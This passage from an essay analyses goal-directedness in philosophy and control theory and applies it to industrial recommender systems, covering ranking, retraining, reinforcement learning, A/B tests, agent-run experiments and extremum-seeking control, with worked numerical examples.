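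It is less settled what baseball fielders control as they run to catch a fly ball. According to Marken, researchers have proposed at least three answers. Fielders might keep the path of the ball's image straight, keep its acceleration at zero, or keep it rising at a steady speed. Marken favours steady speed, and wrote a simulation in which the fielder controls only that. The simulated fielder still sees the ball follow a nearly straight path, much like the paths that other researchers had filmed from real fielders' shoulders and taken as evidence that fielders control straightness. The filmed paths therefore fit both straightness and steady speed. To distinguish the two, an experimenter would need to disturb the speed of the image without bending its path, or the reverse.

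### The pendulum that returns to rest

A pendulum seems to meet several of these criteria without having a goal. When pushed to one side, it swings back and eventually comes to rest at the bottom of its arc, so it is persistent. It ends up there from any starting position, so it is also plastic. A marble in a bowl and the cooling coffee are similar cases. Bedau calls the task of excluding such cases the equilibrium problem. The figures in the worked example could equally come from a quantity that naturally drifts back towards *r*.

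Nagel tried to exclude pendulums by requiring the variables in a goal-directed system to be independent of one another. When a Watt governor is not attached to its engine, its arms can be at any angle while the engine runs at any speed. The attachment makes one depend on the other, whereas the forces on a pendulum depend on each other by the laws of physics. This sounds promising, but Nagel did not specify exactly which variables have to be independent. Bedau examines six versions of the requirement and rejects them all:

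- At least two independent variables must govern the system. A pendulum on a rubber band meets this condition, because its length changes with the temperature.
- There must be two independent restoring forces. A steel bob with a magnet below it has both magnetism and gravity.
- The restoring forces must also be coordinated. This excludes the pendulum with the magnet, but it excludes the kidneys and muscles too, because each responds separately to the water in the blood.
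- The disturbing forces must be independent of the restoring forces. Hardly any working control system meets this condition, since control consists in matching one to the other.
- Any match between the two must come from the structure of the system. A bowl's shape helps return the marble to the bottom, and breaking the bowl ends the match.
- The causal connection must not be simple and direct. Bedau answers with a pendulum that hangs from a balloon, has an electromagnet powered by a distant waterfall, and changes length with the traffic on the Golden Gate Bridge.

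Bedau concludes that adding complexity will not solve the problem, and that what the pendulum lacks is value. On this view, a system that returns to equilibrium is goal-directed only if returning benefits something. A marble in a bowl would be part of a goal-directed system if it served as an animal's organ of balance, or if a person used it to check whether a table was steady, even though it would move just as it did before.

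Value separates many of the examples correctly, but it can exclude systems that appear to pursue a goal. Tugby recalls Rosenblueth and Wiener's point that a weapon could end up organised to kill innocent people, contrary to its designer's intentions. Such a weapon might benefit nobody, yet the people running from it would have good reason to say that it was chasing them. Bedau could reply that it only behaves as if it had a goal. But what those people most need to know is that dodging will not help, and they would not learn this from a definition that excludes the weapon.

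Powers's requirement that a system must sense what it controls is a better reply to the pendulum example. Holding a warm hand around a thermostat's sensor will turn off the heater even though the room is cold. This kind of interference is impossible with a pendulum, because its position affects the force on it directly, without any signal in between. Breaking the bowl is different because it removes the restoring force, whereas the hand leaves the heater as powerful as before and only gives the thermostat a false reading. The pendulum connected to the Golden Gate Bridge receives a signal about traffic but none about the position of its bob. Checking Powers's requirement means looking inside the system or at least interfering with its sensors, which goes beyond comparing movements from the outside.

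Some philosophers would accept the pendulum as goal-directed to a small degree. McShea and Babcock reject the assumption that goal-directedness is all or nothing, and a marble does recover from a narrow range of disturbances. Nagel worried that if every return to equilibrium counted, the term would apply to nearly every process and distinguish nothing. A graded scale helps with that worry only if people measure the degrees, for instance by recording how large and varied the disturbances can be before the system stops recovering.

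Bennett's *Folk-Psychological Explanations* sets a much higher standard. If a single simple mechanism ties the movement of a chameleon's tongue to the position of the fly it catches, Bennett takes this as evidence against explaining the catch by what the chameleon wants and thinks, even though it seems to want the fly. The thermostat and the pendulum both fail this standard. Passing the disturbance test is good evidence of control, but not of desires or beliefs.

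### The system that never reaches its goal

Tugby's "problem of failure" concerns systems that have a goal but rarely or never reach it, such as a heat-seeking missile that misses every time. If an account bases goals on the outcomes a system achieves, it is unclear how such a missile differs from something with no goal.

The usual way to identify a system's goal is to look at what would have happened in other circumstances. A missile has the target as its goal because it would have hit the target if, say, its fins had been larger. Tugby argues that this test is harder to state than it looks. Suppose a cat is waiting for a mouse, but if one appeared, the cat's owner would immediately offer it salmon and it would lose interest in the mouse. Catching a mouse is the cat's goal now, even though it would not catch one that came out. Tugby compares the cat to a live wire with a device that cuts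 the power as soon as anything touches it. The wire is live, even though nobody who touched it would get a shock.

Adding that the cat would catch the mouse if no obstacle prevented it does not help, because nobody can list every possible obstacle, and the statement is trivially true if an obstacle is simply anything that prevents the catch. Tugby suggests treating goal-directedness as a real property of the system, which explains how it would behave in other circumstances but does not consist in that behaviour. This may be right about what goals are, but an experimenter also needs a method for finding them.

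In discussing a different dispute, Okasha distinguishes what makes a process goal-directed from how people can tell that it is. The distinction helps here because the problem of failure is mainly a problem for definitions. A test has to provide evidence, which can be good without covering every imaginable case. If the owner's salmon spoils one trial, the experimenter can run another without the owner.

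Many systems that fail to reach a goal still show clear evidence of having one. In the worked example, the quantity never returns to its reference value while the push continues, but it falls by only 2, compared with 10 if nothing corrected it. Suppose the system can correct by at most 0.5 per step. The quantity then falls by 5.5 in ten steps and keeps falling, so an observer who judged by success would see only decline. But if the experimenter reduces the push from 1 to 0.4, the quantity starts to climb by 0.1 per step and eventually settles 0.8 below the reference value. Changing the size of the disturbance reveals a goal that the system could not reach under the original conditions.

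A system that overcorrects is harder to test. When a patient's hand swings more and more widely as it lifts a glass, its position varies more than expected. Powers's stability factor would be positive, which he reads as a sign of positive feedback, so it would give the wrong answer about what the patient is trying to do. An experimenter would have to check whether each movement starts in the direction that would reduce the error. With a machine, the experimenter might be able to weaken the correction and see whether the swings die away.

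Another difficult case, which Tugby takes from the philosopher Douglas Ehring, is a bird of prey that tries to kill but regularly only wounds. Judged only by results, its goal would seem to be wounding. An experimenter could check whether the bird keeps attacking once the prey is wounded. In one version of the story, strange shadows cast by the prey confuse the bird, so the experimenter could also change the lighting. Together, these checks would distinguish a goal of killing from a goal of wounding, though neither would settle every possible case.

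Barandiaran and Rama, in *Sensorimotor teleology and goal-directedness*, instead treat failure as a lack of coordination within or between a system's own goals. They apply this account to a well-known error in infants, who keep reaching for a toy where they found it before, even after watching someone hide it elsewhere. The account suits creatures with several goals and habits that can conflict. It is less helpful for a thermostat whose heater is too small to warm the room, because the thermostat has no conflicting goals or habits.

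### The mouse that is not there

The philosopher Israel Scheffler imagined a cat crouching in front of a mousehole where no mouse appears. If the hole is empty, no mouse can send the cat a signal, so an account that requires signals from the goal seems to imply that the cat has no goal. Considering what the cat would do in other circumstances helps only partly. The cat would chase a mouse if one came out. But as Tugby explains, Scheffler pointed out that it would also go for a bowl of cream if somebody put one nearby, so its crouching is compatible with both goals.

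Powers's view that systems control what they sense provides the best reply. The cat can respond to the smell of a mouse, or to a scratching noise, even when there is no mouse. An experimenter could play a recording of scratching at the hole, then move the loudspeaker to another hole and see whether the cat follows. As for the cream, a cat's willingness to abandon one activity for another does not show that the second was the aim of the first. The experimenter could check whether the cat's choice of hole, posture and timing varied with signs of mice or with signs of cream.

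A greylag goose rolls an egg back into its nest by reaching its neck over the egg and drawing it in with its bill. If a researcher removes the egg partway through, the goose continues the movement without it. Konrad Lorenz and Niko Tinbergen explained this as a fixed action pattern, which runs to its end once it has started. Marken suggests that the goose is trying to maintain the pressure of the egg against its bill, and keeps pulling because the pressure has disappeared. Marken compares this to a computer task in which people use a mouse to keep a cursor on a target. When the program secretly disconnects the mouse, they keep moving it for a while as if it still worked.

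Nudging the egg to one side during the roll would be more informative than removing it, because both explanations predict that the goose will continue without the egg. A fixed pattern would continue unchanged after the nudge, whereas a goose controlling the pressure should move its bill to compensate. The goose might also combine the two, with a fixed pull towards the nest and a sideways correction that depends on the egg.

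Some philosophers say the missing object is inside the system, as a representation of the goal. For example, a thermostat's dial can be set to 30 degrees even if the room never reaches that temperature. Tugby doubts that such simple devices literally represent anything. But if a machine has a setting, an engineer can test for a goal by changing the setting, as with the cruise control, without resolving that question.

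### What a disturbance test can establish

A successful disturbance test shows that a system's actions kept a variable steadier than it would otherwise have been, over the range of disturbances tried. *Mechanism and purpose* (2012) proposes that explanations in terms of goals rely on an invariant relation between a goal and the means to it. The test gives direct evidence of such a relation, because the experimenter changes the circumstances and observes that the means change while the result stays much the same.

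The test reveals much less about how the system works inside. In one of Powers's experiments, the computer changed how strongly the handle moved the cursor, so that the same movement had more effect near the edges of the screen than in the middle. Most people noticed nothing and kept the cursor about as steady as before. Their handle movements followed a different curve because the computer's setting had changed, not because the people had. Powers concluded that the relation between a disturbance and a response can reflect the organism's surroundings even when it seems to describe the organism itself. Two systems that work very differently inside could therefore pass the same test with nearly identical results.

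The test also assumes that the experimenter knows roughly what would have happened without control, which is easy for a cursor on a screen and much harder for a person's viewing habits. A test of a feed would need an estimate of how much watch time would have changed if the ranking had not responded. If that estimate is too high, the experimenter will infer control where there is none. The disturbance also has to affect the variable being tested without affecting the other candidate variables in the same way, as with the lamp and the plankton.

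The test must also last long enough for the system to respond. A thermostat that checks the temperature every ten minutes will look inert to someone who opens a window for one minute. An ultrastable system might do badly at first and then reorganise itself, so a short test could miss its ability to recover. The reference value must stay constant during the test, or the experimenter must track it. Powers measured where each person held the cursor before switching on the disturbance, because people did not always choose the position he had in mind. If the cat has turned to the salmon by the time the experimenter moves the loudspeaker, its failure to follow the sound is no evidence about what it wanted a minute earlier.

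Finally, the test requires someone to know what the disturbance was. In Powers's tracking experiments, the handle's correlation with the disturbance was usually above 0.99, where 1 is a perfect match, while its correlation with the controlled cursor was usually below 0.1. Yet the people could see the disturbance only through its effect on the cursor. An analyst who had only a record of the cursor and the handle would probably discard the cursor as irrelevant, although it was what the person was controlling.

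## The feedback loops in a deployed recommender

Under the 1943 definition, whether behaviour has feedback can depend on how long an observer watches, and a recommender works on several time scales. Its software orders a batch of posts in less than a second, uses the reactions to choose the next batch, and retrains its models over hours or days. Over weeks, staff test new versions and keep the ones that score better. The slower processes change what the faster ones hold fixed, such as the weights in a score. The processes also measure different things against different standards, so one can correct errors while another does not.

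### A single ranking

*Reinforcing User Retention in a Billion Scale Short Video Recommender System* (Cai, Zuo and colleagues, 2023) describes a recommender at Kuaishou, a Chinese short-video platform, that answers each request with six videos. Eight models predict the user's reactions to every candidate video, including watch time, likes and comments. The software combines the predictions in a weighted score, with weights between 0 and 4, and sends the six videos that score highest. A later Kuaishou system, described in *OneRec Technical Report* (2025), must respond within half a second and receives more than 400,000 requests every second.

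The user's reactions to the six videos cannot change their order, because the user has not yet seen them. A single ranking is therefore behaviour without feedback, like the frog's strike at the fly. The For You timeline in X's published code has the same limitation.

No level of engagement serves as a reference value either. The software ranks a video that scores 3.1 above one that scores 2.8, just as it would rank 0.31 above 0.28.

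In *Risks Deriving from the Agential Profiles of Modern AI Systems*, the philosopher Barnaby Crook rates a YouTube-style recommender on eight dimensions of agency. It rates low to moderate on autonomy, because it acts only when a user prompts it, but high on goal-directedness, because its developers trained it to maximise watch time. The autonomy rating does not matter to the 1943 definition, since a thermostat also acts only when the room cools. The goal-directedness rating is harder to accept for a single ranking. Crook defines goal-directedness as reliably bringing about particular states of affairs across varied contexts, but supports the rating with the training objective. If engineers froze the trained model and its inputs, it would keep producing the same rankings even if watch time collapsed, so any correction has to come from the slower processes.

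### Updates within a session

The user's reactions to one batch become inputs for the next. The system that Cai and colleagues describe uses the 18 videos from the user's previous three requests, six per request, and the user's reactions to them. OneRec uses the last 20 interactions, including how long the user played each video and whether the user liked or disliked it. It also uses 256 earlier interactions that went especially well and a compressed history of up to 100,000 videos. This loop changes only the model's inputs, not the model itself. Each cycle lasts about as long as the user takes to get through a batch.

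Suppose the software predicts 30 seconds of viewing for a cooking video and 20 for a football video. The user skips two cooking videos, so the prediction for cooking falls to 12 seconds and the next batch opens with football. Viewing then recovers. This looks like error correction, because the software changed its action after viewing fell and the change was followed by a recovery.

But the software would also have switched to football even if viewing had not fallen. If the user had watched the cooking videos for the full 30 seconds, and then a football video for so long that the prediction for football rose to 40, football would have come first. The software switches because the order of the predictions changes, not because viewing falls below some level. If the user skips nearly everything, so that the predictions fall to 5 and 3 seconds, the software still puts the higher one first. A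 thermostat's heater produces more heat as the room gets colder, but the ranking software has nothing equivalent to turn up.

*Top-K Off-Policy Correction for a REINFORCE Recommender System* (Chen, Beutel and colleagues, 2018) describes a YouTube recommender with even less information about its failures. A neural network kept a running summary of each user and updated it after each event. The summary left out recommendations the user had ignored, on the assumption that the user probably had not noticed them. This saved computation, and the assumption may often have been right. But when a user clicked nothing on a page of recommendations, the summary did not change, so it gave the recommender no sign of the failure.

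### Retraining on prediction error

Retraining is the clearest case of negative feedback in a recommender. The software records what users did, compares this with the model's predictions, and changes the model's parameters to reduce the difference. OneRec trains continuously on about 18 billion examples a day, and YouTube's 2018 system trained continuously on records less than 24 hours old.

Suppose a model predicts that 30 per cent of users will watch a video to the end, but only 10 per cent do. If each round of training removes half of the error, the prediction goes from 30 to 20, 15 and then 12.5 per cent. If 50 per cent had watched to the end, the prediction would have gone from 30 to 40, 45 and then 47.5 per cent. The error shrinks by the same amounts in both cases, and the training has worked equally well.

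The reference value here is the users' actual behaviour, and training adjusts the prediction to match it. If a school holiday changes what people watch, the error grows and further training reduces it, as a control system should. So retraining meets the 1943 conditions, but its goal is accurate prediction, not engagement.

Real systems measure the error with a "loss", often the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to what happened. If the model gave the user's next video a probability of 0.2, the loss is about 1.61. If it gave 0.5, the loss is about 0.69. OneRec's first training stage minimises this kind of loss for predictions of the next video. *OneRec Technical Report* notes that because the examples come from videos the previous recommender chose to show, a model trained only to predict them cannot do much better than that recommender.

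Engineers can bring engagement into retraining by choosing which examples to use. In a later stage, OneRec discards the half of viewing sessions with the shortest playing time and trains on the rest. The model is still only learning to predict, but it now predicts what happens in longer sessions, so it should favour videos associated with long viewing. But the cut-off is relative. If four sessions last 2, 5, 9 and 20 minutes, the software keeps the last two. It would keep the same two if all four were half as long, and the training would not reflect the drop in viewing.

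### Reinforcement learning from later rewards

Stray and colleagues wrote in 2022 that recommenders had difficulty with long-term outcomes, such as keeping subscribers. Reinforcement learning is the most direct attempt to address this problem. In YouTube's 2018 system, the reward for a recommended video included the user's activity over the next 4 to 10 hours, but was zero if the user did not click. The system only nominated candidates, which a separate model then ranked.

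The learning was slower and less direct than "trial and reward" suggests. Chen and colleagues explain that their learner had no real-time control over what users saw. It learned from logs that arrived every few hours, and other systems had made many of the recommendations in them. *Session-Level Optimization for Large-Scale Retrieval using REINFORCE with Multi-Step Off-Policy Correction* (2026) describes a more recent system that has the same restriction and trains only on records that another policy produced.

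A recommender trained on another system's records can reproduce that system's biases. Chen and colleagues simulated ten items worth 1 to 10 points, with an old recommender that showed the worst item ten times as often as the best. Without a correction, the new recommender shows each item in proportion to its value multiplied by how often the old one showed it. It therefore shows the best item (10 × 1) as often as the worst (1 × 10). The correction gives more weight to a record when the new recommender is more likely than the old one to choose that item. With it, the new recommender learned to show the best item every time.

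On YouTube, the correction nearly tripled the share of nominations that went to videos outside the top ranks. It did not measurably change viewing time, but users watched 0.53 per cent more videos. A further change, adapting the method to recommend a whole page of videos instead of one, raised viewing time by 0.85 per cent.

### Minimising the time until a user returns

Kuaishou went further and trained a model to bring people back sooner. For each request, Cai and colleagues' model chooses the eight ranking weights to shorten the gaps between the end of one session and the start of the next. It adds up the gaps over future sessions, discounting each by a further 5 per cent, so it can choose weights that lengthen the next gap if they shorten later ones enough.

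A simulation built from records of real users supports looking ahead. Simulated users returned after an average of 2.001 days with a basic recommender that considered only the next gap between visits, and after 1.961 days with one that also considered later gaps.

The system also compares each gap with a forecast. A user who returns after 12 hours when the forecast was 10 gets a ratio of 1.2, and one who returns after 12 hours when the forecast was 20 gets 0.6. Training pushes this ratio as low as it can instead of holding it at 1, so the forecast doesn't act as a reference value. Events outside the app also affect when people return, which makes the gaps a noisy measure of how well the ranking worked. Cai and colleagues introduced the forecast to reduce that noise in the training signal, not to counteract the events.

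This could arguably still count as error correction. A gap cannot be shorter than zero, so an observer could call zero the reference value and the whole gap the error. The goal would then be a user who comes back the moment they leave. That is unattainable, but the 1943 definition does not require success. However, the same reasoning would give a system that maximises watch time a reference value of 24 hours a day, and almost every maximiser would count as a regulator.

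Kuaishou compared the system with its usual method of searching for good weights. The system's advantage grew for about 100 days, by which time users in the test group were opening the app 0.450 per cent more often. The number of daily users was 0.2 per cent higher, and the share of users who returned the next day was 0.053 per cent higher.

Other platforms pursue the same aim using behaviour they can measure sooner. *Save, Revisit, Retain* (2025) describes how Pinterest ranks images partly by the chance that a user will save them and come back to them later. In a test with 24 million users, this raised the number of active users by 0.1 per cent. Kuaishou has trained a system on the long-run value of the relationship between a user and a video maker. *Reinforce Lifelong Interaction Value of User-Author Pairs for Large-Scale Recommendation Systems* (2025) reports that the system raised average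 watch time by 0.131 per cent and weekly retention by 0.021 per cent.

### Reinforcement learning without planning

Some systems use reinforcement learning without looking ahead. OneRec generates 512 candidate videos for a user, and a second model scores each one by combining predicted reactions such as clicks, likes and long views. Training makes videos that score above the group's average more likely and the others less likely. If three videos score 0.2, 0.3 and 0.7, the average is 0.4 and only the third becomes more likely. As the model improves, the average rises and a video needs a higher score to beat it, so the system always has more to correct.

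The next version replaced most of these predicted reactions with real ones. *OneRec-V2 Technical Report* (2025) describes how the software compares the time a user spent on a video with the time the same user spent on earlier videos of similar length. If the user played it for at least as long as 16 of 20 such videos, it scores 0.8. The highest-scoring quarter of videos in each batch of training examples count as successes, videos that users marked as disliked count as failures, and the software ignores the rest.

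If everybody's viewing time halved, a quarter of the videos would still count as successes, so the system would keep learning which videos did relatively well, with no sign of the overall drop. Both versions also reward one video at a time and do not add up what happens in later sessions. Kuaishou chose playing time as the reward because it tracks two measures the company cares about more: time in the app and how much people use it over seven days. A platform's use of reinforcement learning is therefore not evidence that its system gives up engagement now for more later.

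*OneRec-V2 Technical Report* also includes an experiment on whether it matters that a system learns from the results of its own actions. One version learned only from videos that Kuaishou's older recommender had shown. Another learned from about the same number of examples, but some of them came from OneRec's own recommendations. On the main app, compared with the first OneRec, the results were:

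| Measure | Learned only from the older system's videos | Learned from its own videos too |
|---|---|---|
| Time in the app | +0.165% | +0.227% |
| Watch time | +1.054% | +0.648% |
| Videos viewed | −0.901% | +0.716% |
| Comments | −4.982% | +6.392% |

Most measures improved when the system could learn from its own results, although the gain in watch time shrank. This is good evidence that the feedback affects what the system does, but not that the system has a reference value, because a maximiser would also benefit from feedback on its own actions.

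*KuaiRecV2* (2026) tested recommenders on a month of records from 124,000 Kuaishou users. It found that unrestricted reinforcement learning could make them perform worse in the long term, even by the platform's own measures.

### The company's experiments

All the gains above come from A/B tests. The company randomly assigns some users to a new version and others to the current one, then compares the averages. In *PROMISE* (2026), Kuaishou gave a new search method to about 20 million users of its main app and compared them with another 20 million for seven days. Total time in the app was 0.121 per cent higher, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 0.04 to 0.20. *Multi-Decoder OneRec* (2026) reports a seven-day test at Kwai Brazil, where usage time per device is the "core product metric". The gain of 0.37 per cent would be about 13 seconds a day for somebody who uses the app for an hour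 a day.

| Source | Platform | Measure | Reported gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues | YouTube | Viewing time | 0.85% |
| Cai and colleagues | Kuaishou | How often users open the app | 0.450% |
| *OneRec Technical Report* | Kuaishou | Time in the app | 0.54% |
| *OneRec Technical Report* | Kuaishou Lite | Time in the app | 1.24% |
| *PROMISE* | Kuaishou | Time in the app | 0.121% |
| *Multi-Decoder OneRec* | Kwai Brazil | Usage time per device | 0.37% |

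Small gains can accumulate because each winning version becomes the baseline for the next candidate. Five successive gains of 0.2 per cent would add about 1 per cent if they all lasted. But readers cannot simply add up published results. Chen and colleagues point out that once YouTube adopts a change, the new system supplies the training data for the next experiment, so later results are not comparable with the earlier system.

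This process selects for engagement more directly than retraining does, because staff choose versions by how much people use the app. But it compares versions with each other, not with a fixed level. Suppose users of the current version watch for 50 minutes a day and users of the new one for 50.1, a gain of 0.2 per cent. If a heatwave then sends people outdoors and the figures fall to 40 and 40.08, the gain is still 0.2 per cent. Random assignment is useful because it cancels out anything that affects both groups equally, but for the same reason the test cannot detect a general fall in viewing. Somebody at the company would have to notice that in the totals.

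### Software that runs the experiments

Companies have begun to hand much of this work to AI agents. *Self-Evolving Recommendation System* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes a system at YouTube in which language models propose changes to the recommender, write the code and run the tests. One agent runs every five minutes and mostly looks for changes that reduce the model's prediction error on past data. Another runs once a day, picks the most promising candidates for live tests, and ranks them by "north star" business metrics. The agents share a journal of past results. People supply the initial idea and review the results at the end.

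Wang and colleagues present this as two nested problems. The inner problem is finding the model parameters with the lowest loss, and the outer problem is finding the design whose trained model gets the highest business metrics within limits such as cost. They separate the two because a model can get better at predicting a badly chosen reward while users become less satisfied.

The agents can also rewrite the reward. One added a signal for whether the user was actively engaging with the site, which raised the main metric for that part of YouTube by 0.17 per cent. In another case, an agent found better settings for an existing reward in two weeks, after engineers had tried for months. The team had been running about one to ten experiments a week, and this rose to about a hundred. An observer who treated the objective as a fixed property of the software would miss these changes.

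*AgentX* (2026) describes Kuaishou's version, which gives each live test a verdict of keep, extend or discard and records why tests failed so that later proposals can avoid the same problems. In three weeks it turned 374 ideas into 10 changes fit to launch, which raised time in the app by 0.561 per cent. *RecEvolve* (2026) reports a similar cycle on another large production system. In *AutoRSE* (2026), however, agents that had 12 hours to improve a leading algorithm usually succeeded through engineering refinements and rarely improved its core.

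These cycles somewhat resemble Ashby's ultrastable system, but that system searches for a new rule only while an essential variable is outside its safe limits, whereas the agents at YouTube and Kuaishou keep searching even when nothing has gone wrong.

### Limits and numerical targets

Companies do use fixed numbers in one part of this process, the limits on side effects. The instructions for YouTube's daily agent include such limits, with an example in which a certain metric must not rise by more than 1 per cent. Under that limit, the agent should not promote a candidate that raises the metric by 1.4 per cent, even if the candidate improves the main metric. AgentX has graded limits. It blocks changes that do severe damage and refers those that do moderate damage to people, who can approve them if the gain is large enough.

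A limit of this kind is a reference value, and at Kuaishou the response depends on the size of the breach. AgentX protects retention, among other measures, so this part of the process defends a form of engagement against decline, but only decline caused by the company's own changes. The measurements still compare a test group with a control group, so a general loss of interest in the app would not trigger the limit.

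Companies can close this gap by setting a target for the total. The best-known example is YouTube's goal of a billion hours of viewing a day. At 900 million hours a day, the error would be 100 million, and managers could respond by assigning more engineers to the problem. The target is a literal reference value, but it is held by people rather than by the recommender. The reward in YouTube's 2018 system came from the activity of individual users and did not depend on whether the daily total was 900 million hours or a billion. A target also works as negative feedback only if effort depends on the error. If staff would have worked just as hard at 1.1 billion hours, the target was a milestone and did not regulate their effort.

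The answer therefore depends on where an observer draws the system's boundary. For ranking, retraining and reinforcement learning, the observer can draw it around the software and count users as part of the surroundings. For experiments, limits and targets, it has to include the staff and agents who read the results. The table leaves out the condition that a system supply its own energy, because all of these systems meet it.

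| Process | Time for one cycle | Is there a specific goal? | Do signals return during the behaviour? | Does the change oppose an error? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single ranking | Under half a second | No | No | No |
| Updates within a session | One batch of videos | No | Yes | No, the software picks the highest prediction |
| Retraining | Hours to a day | Yes, accurate predictions | Yes | Yes, it reduces inaccuracy |
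| Reinforcement learning on viewing | Hours to days | No | Yes, but often about another system's choices | No, it favours whatever did relatively well |
| Reinforcement learning on return visits | Hours to days | Only if a gap of zero counts | Yes | Only if a gap of zero counts |
| A/B tests | A week or more | No, only to beat the current version | Yes, except for changes that affect both groups | No |
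| Limits on side effects | A week or more | Yes, a stated limit | Yes, with the same exception | Yes, by blocking the change |
| Target for total viewing | As often as staff check | Yes, a stated total | Yes | Only if effort depends on the gap |

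## Maximising engagement without a target level

A regulator, such as a thermostat set to 20 degrees, holds a quantity near a reference value. A recommender built to raise watch time is instead a maximiser, which pushes a quantity as high as it can. It has no level at which it stops, because it favours 61 minutes over 60 and 62 over 61. Rosenblueth and colleagues required purposeful behaviour to be directed at a specific final condition, and excluded the clock because it has none. Read strictly, their definition would also exclude the maximiser, however good it is at keeping people watching.

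Other fields use "goal" differently. *An Analysis of the Interaction Between Intelligent Software Agents and Human Users* (Burr, Cristianini and Ladyman, 2018) describes a recommender as an agent whose goal is to maximise the expected rate of clicks. For each action, such an agent multiplies the value of each possible outcome by its probability and adds up the results, then picks the action with the highest total. Suppose value is measured in minutes per visit, and one page has a 10 per cent chance of a 30-minute visit and a 90 per cent chance of a 5-minute one, for an expected 7.5 minutes. Another has equal chances of 12 minutes and 4, for an expected 8, so the agent picks the second page. If every visit were 3 minutes shorter, the totals would be 4.5 and 5, and the agent would still pick the second page, because it only ranks the options and has no target level that counts as enough.

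### Steering by the slope

Control engineers often have to get the most out of a machine without knowing how much it can deliver. Their standard method is extremum-seeking control, which is older than the 1943 essay. *Extremum Seeking From 1922 To 2010* (Tan, Moase and colleagues) traces it to French engineer Maurice Leblanc's proposal for a tram that would draw power from an overhead line without touching it. The air gap between them would keep changing, so Leblanc's mechanism would continually retune the tram's circuit to keep the power at its maximum. Tan and colleagues suspect that nobody ever built it. In 1951, Draper and Li used the method to find the ignition timing that gave an engine the most power. Engineers of the period also called such machines "hill-climbing systems".

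Oliveira (2026), in *Extremum Seeking Control*, compares the method to a cook who adds a little salt, tastes the soup, and uses the change in flavour to decide what to do next. The controller adds a small, regular wobble to its action and measures the output. If the output rises and falls in step with the action, the peak must lie at a higher level of action, so the controller increases it. If the output falls whenever the action rises, the controller decreases the action.

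In symbols, the controller's action is *u* + *a* sin(*ωt*), where *u* is its current best guess and *a* is the size of the wobble. It multiplies the measured output *y* by the same wave and changes its guess at the rate

(*ε*/*a*) × *y* × sin(*ωt*)

where *ε* is a small number that sets the speed of learning. The wave is positive for half of each cycle and negative for the other half, so any constant part of the output cancels out. What remains, on average, is about *ε*/2 times the slope, meaning the change in output for each unit of change in the action. The controller therefore climbs without using the height of the hill.

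The method requires the machine to settle quickly after each change, the wobble to be slower than that settling, and the guess to move more slowly still. In 2000, Krstic and Wang proved that, under suitable assumptions, the controller ends up close to the peak and the designer can make the remaining gap as small as desired.

A maximiser can fit the 1943 definition if its goal is treated as a slope of zero. Krishnamoorthy and Skogestad (2022), in *Real-Time optimization as a feedback control problem*, review methods for running chemical plants cheaply and ask which variable an ordinary controller should hold constant so that the plant runs at its best. Their ideal choice is the slope of the cost, held at zero. Bernardino and Skogestad (2024), in *Optimal measurement-based cost gradient estimate for feedback real-time optimization*, likewise estimate the slope in order to control it to zero.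 By the same reasoning, a maximiser of watch time can be described as a regulator that holds the slope of watch time at zero. The error is then the slope itself, and each correction reduces it.

### A feed with a best mix

Suppose that *x* is the share of cooking videos in a feed, on an arbitrary scale where 0 is today's share, and that users watch for

minutes = 60 − (*x* − 3)²

The software does not have this formula, so it tries *x* = −0.5 and *x* = 0.5 on two groups of users and records 47.75 and 53.75 minutes. The difference is 6 minutes for one unit of *x*, so the slope is 6. If it changes *x* by 0.25 times the slope at each step, it gets the following results.

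| Step | *x* | Minutes watched | Slope |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 51 | 6 |
| 1 | 1.5 | 57.75 | 3 |
| 2 | 2.25 | 59.44 | 1.5 |
| 3 | 2.625 | 59.86 | 0.75 |

The slope halves each time, just as the temperature error did in the thermostat. The updates can also overshoot in the same way. With a step size of 1 instead of 0.25, *x* would alternate between 0 and 6 forever, with 51 minutes of viewing at both values.

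Suppose the feed has settled at *x* = 3 and an outside event removes 20 minutes of viewing at every value of *x*. Viewing falls to 40 minutes, but trials on either side of 3 both give 39.75, so the slope is still zero and the maximiser leaves *x* at 3. A regulator set to 60 minutes would have an error of 20 minutes and would act.

The action might not help. Suppose the regulator adds cooking videos whenever viewing is too low, raising *x* by a tenth of the shortfall. Then *x* goes from 3 to 5, where viewing is 36 minutes, and next to 7.4, where viewing is 20.64 minutes. The correction has become positive feedback, because adding cooking videos past the peak reduces viewing. This would also happen without the outside event if engineers gave this regulator a target above 60. A regulator with an unreachable target therefore still needs information about the slope.

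If the best value of *x* moves from 3 to 5 instead, viewing at 3 drops to 56 minutes and the slope there becomes 4. The maximiser moves *x* to 4, then 4.5, then 4.75, and viewing recovers to 59.94 minutes.

### Is a slope of zero a goal?

At the peak, the mix of videos matches the user's taste as well as it can. This match is a definite relation between the system and something outside it, which is roughly what Rosenblueth and colleagues required. Nobody has to know in advance that the peak is at 3, just as a torpedo can be launched without knowing where the ship will be when it arrives.

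But a slope of zero is a strange goal for a system that supposedly pursues engagement. If users lost all interest and watched nothing, no matter what the feed contained, the slope would be zero everywhere and the system would have no error to correct. On this account, the maximiser reaches its goal whenever no small change would raise viewing, even if users watch very little.

The slope is also zero at the bottom of a valley, so Krishnamoorthy and Skogestad treat a zero slope as a necessary condition for the best result. A hill-climbing system would climb out of a valley after the slightest nudge, but it could stop on a low hill when a higher one exists elsewhere. *Optimization Algorithms as Robust Feedback Controllers* (Hauswirth, Bolognani and colleagues, 2021) simulates a controller that minimises a cost with two equally low points. From the same starting position, the controller reached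 one point, reached the other or ran out of control, depending on how strongly it corrected.

If the platform capped *x* at 2, the slope there would be 2, and the system could never bring the slope to zero. Krishnamoorthy and Skogestad's solution is to hold a quantity at its limit when that limit prevents further improvement, and to use the slope to set whatever the controller can still adjust. The cap would therefore serve as a reference value for the feed after all.

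### Where a recommender gets its slope

Besides an objective to maximise, the system needs a way to find out which changes increase engagement. Hauswirth and colleagues distinguish feedforward optimisation, which solves the problem from existing data and then carries out the answer, from feedback optimisation, which uses measurements of the running system to move towards the best result. A single ranking is feedforward, because users' reactions come too late to alter it.

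A bandit method is closer to extremum seeking. A news site that keeps showing the less popular headline to a few readers is probing, and if readers' tastes reverse, their responses will reveal the change. A plain predictor always shows the headline it currently ranks highest, so its own choices would provide little evidence of the change, though it might learn of it from other users or another recommender's records.

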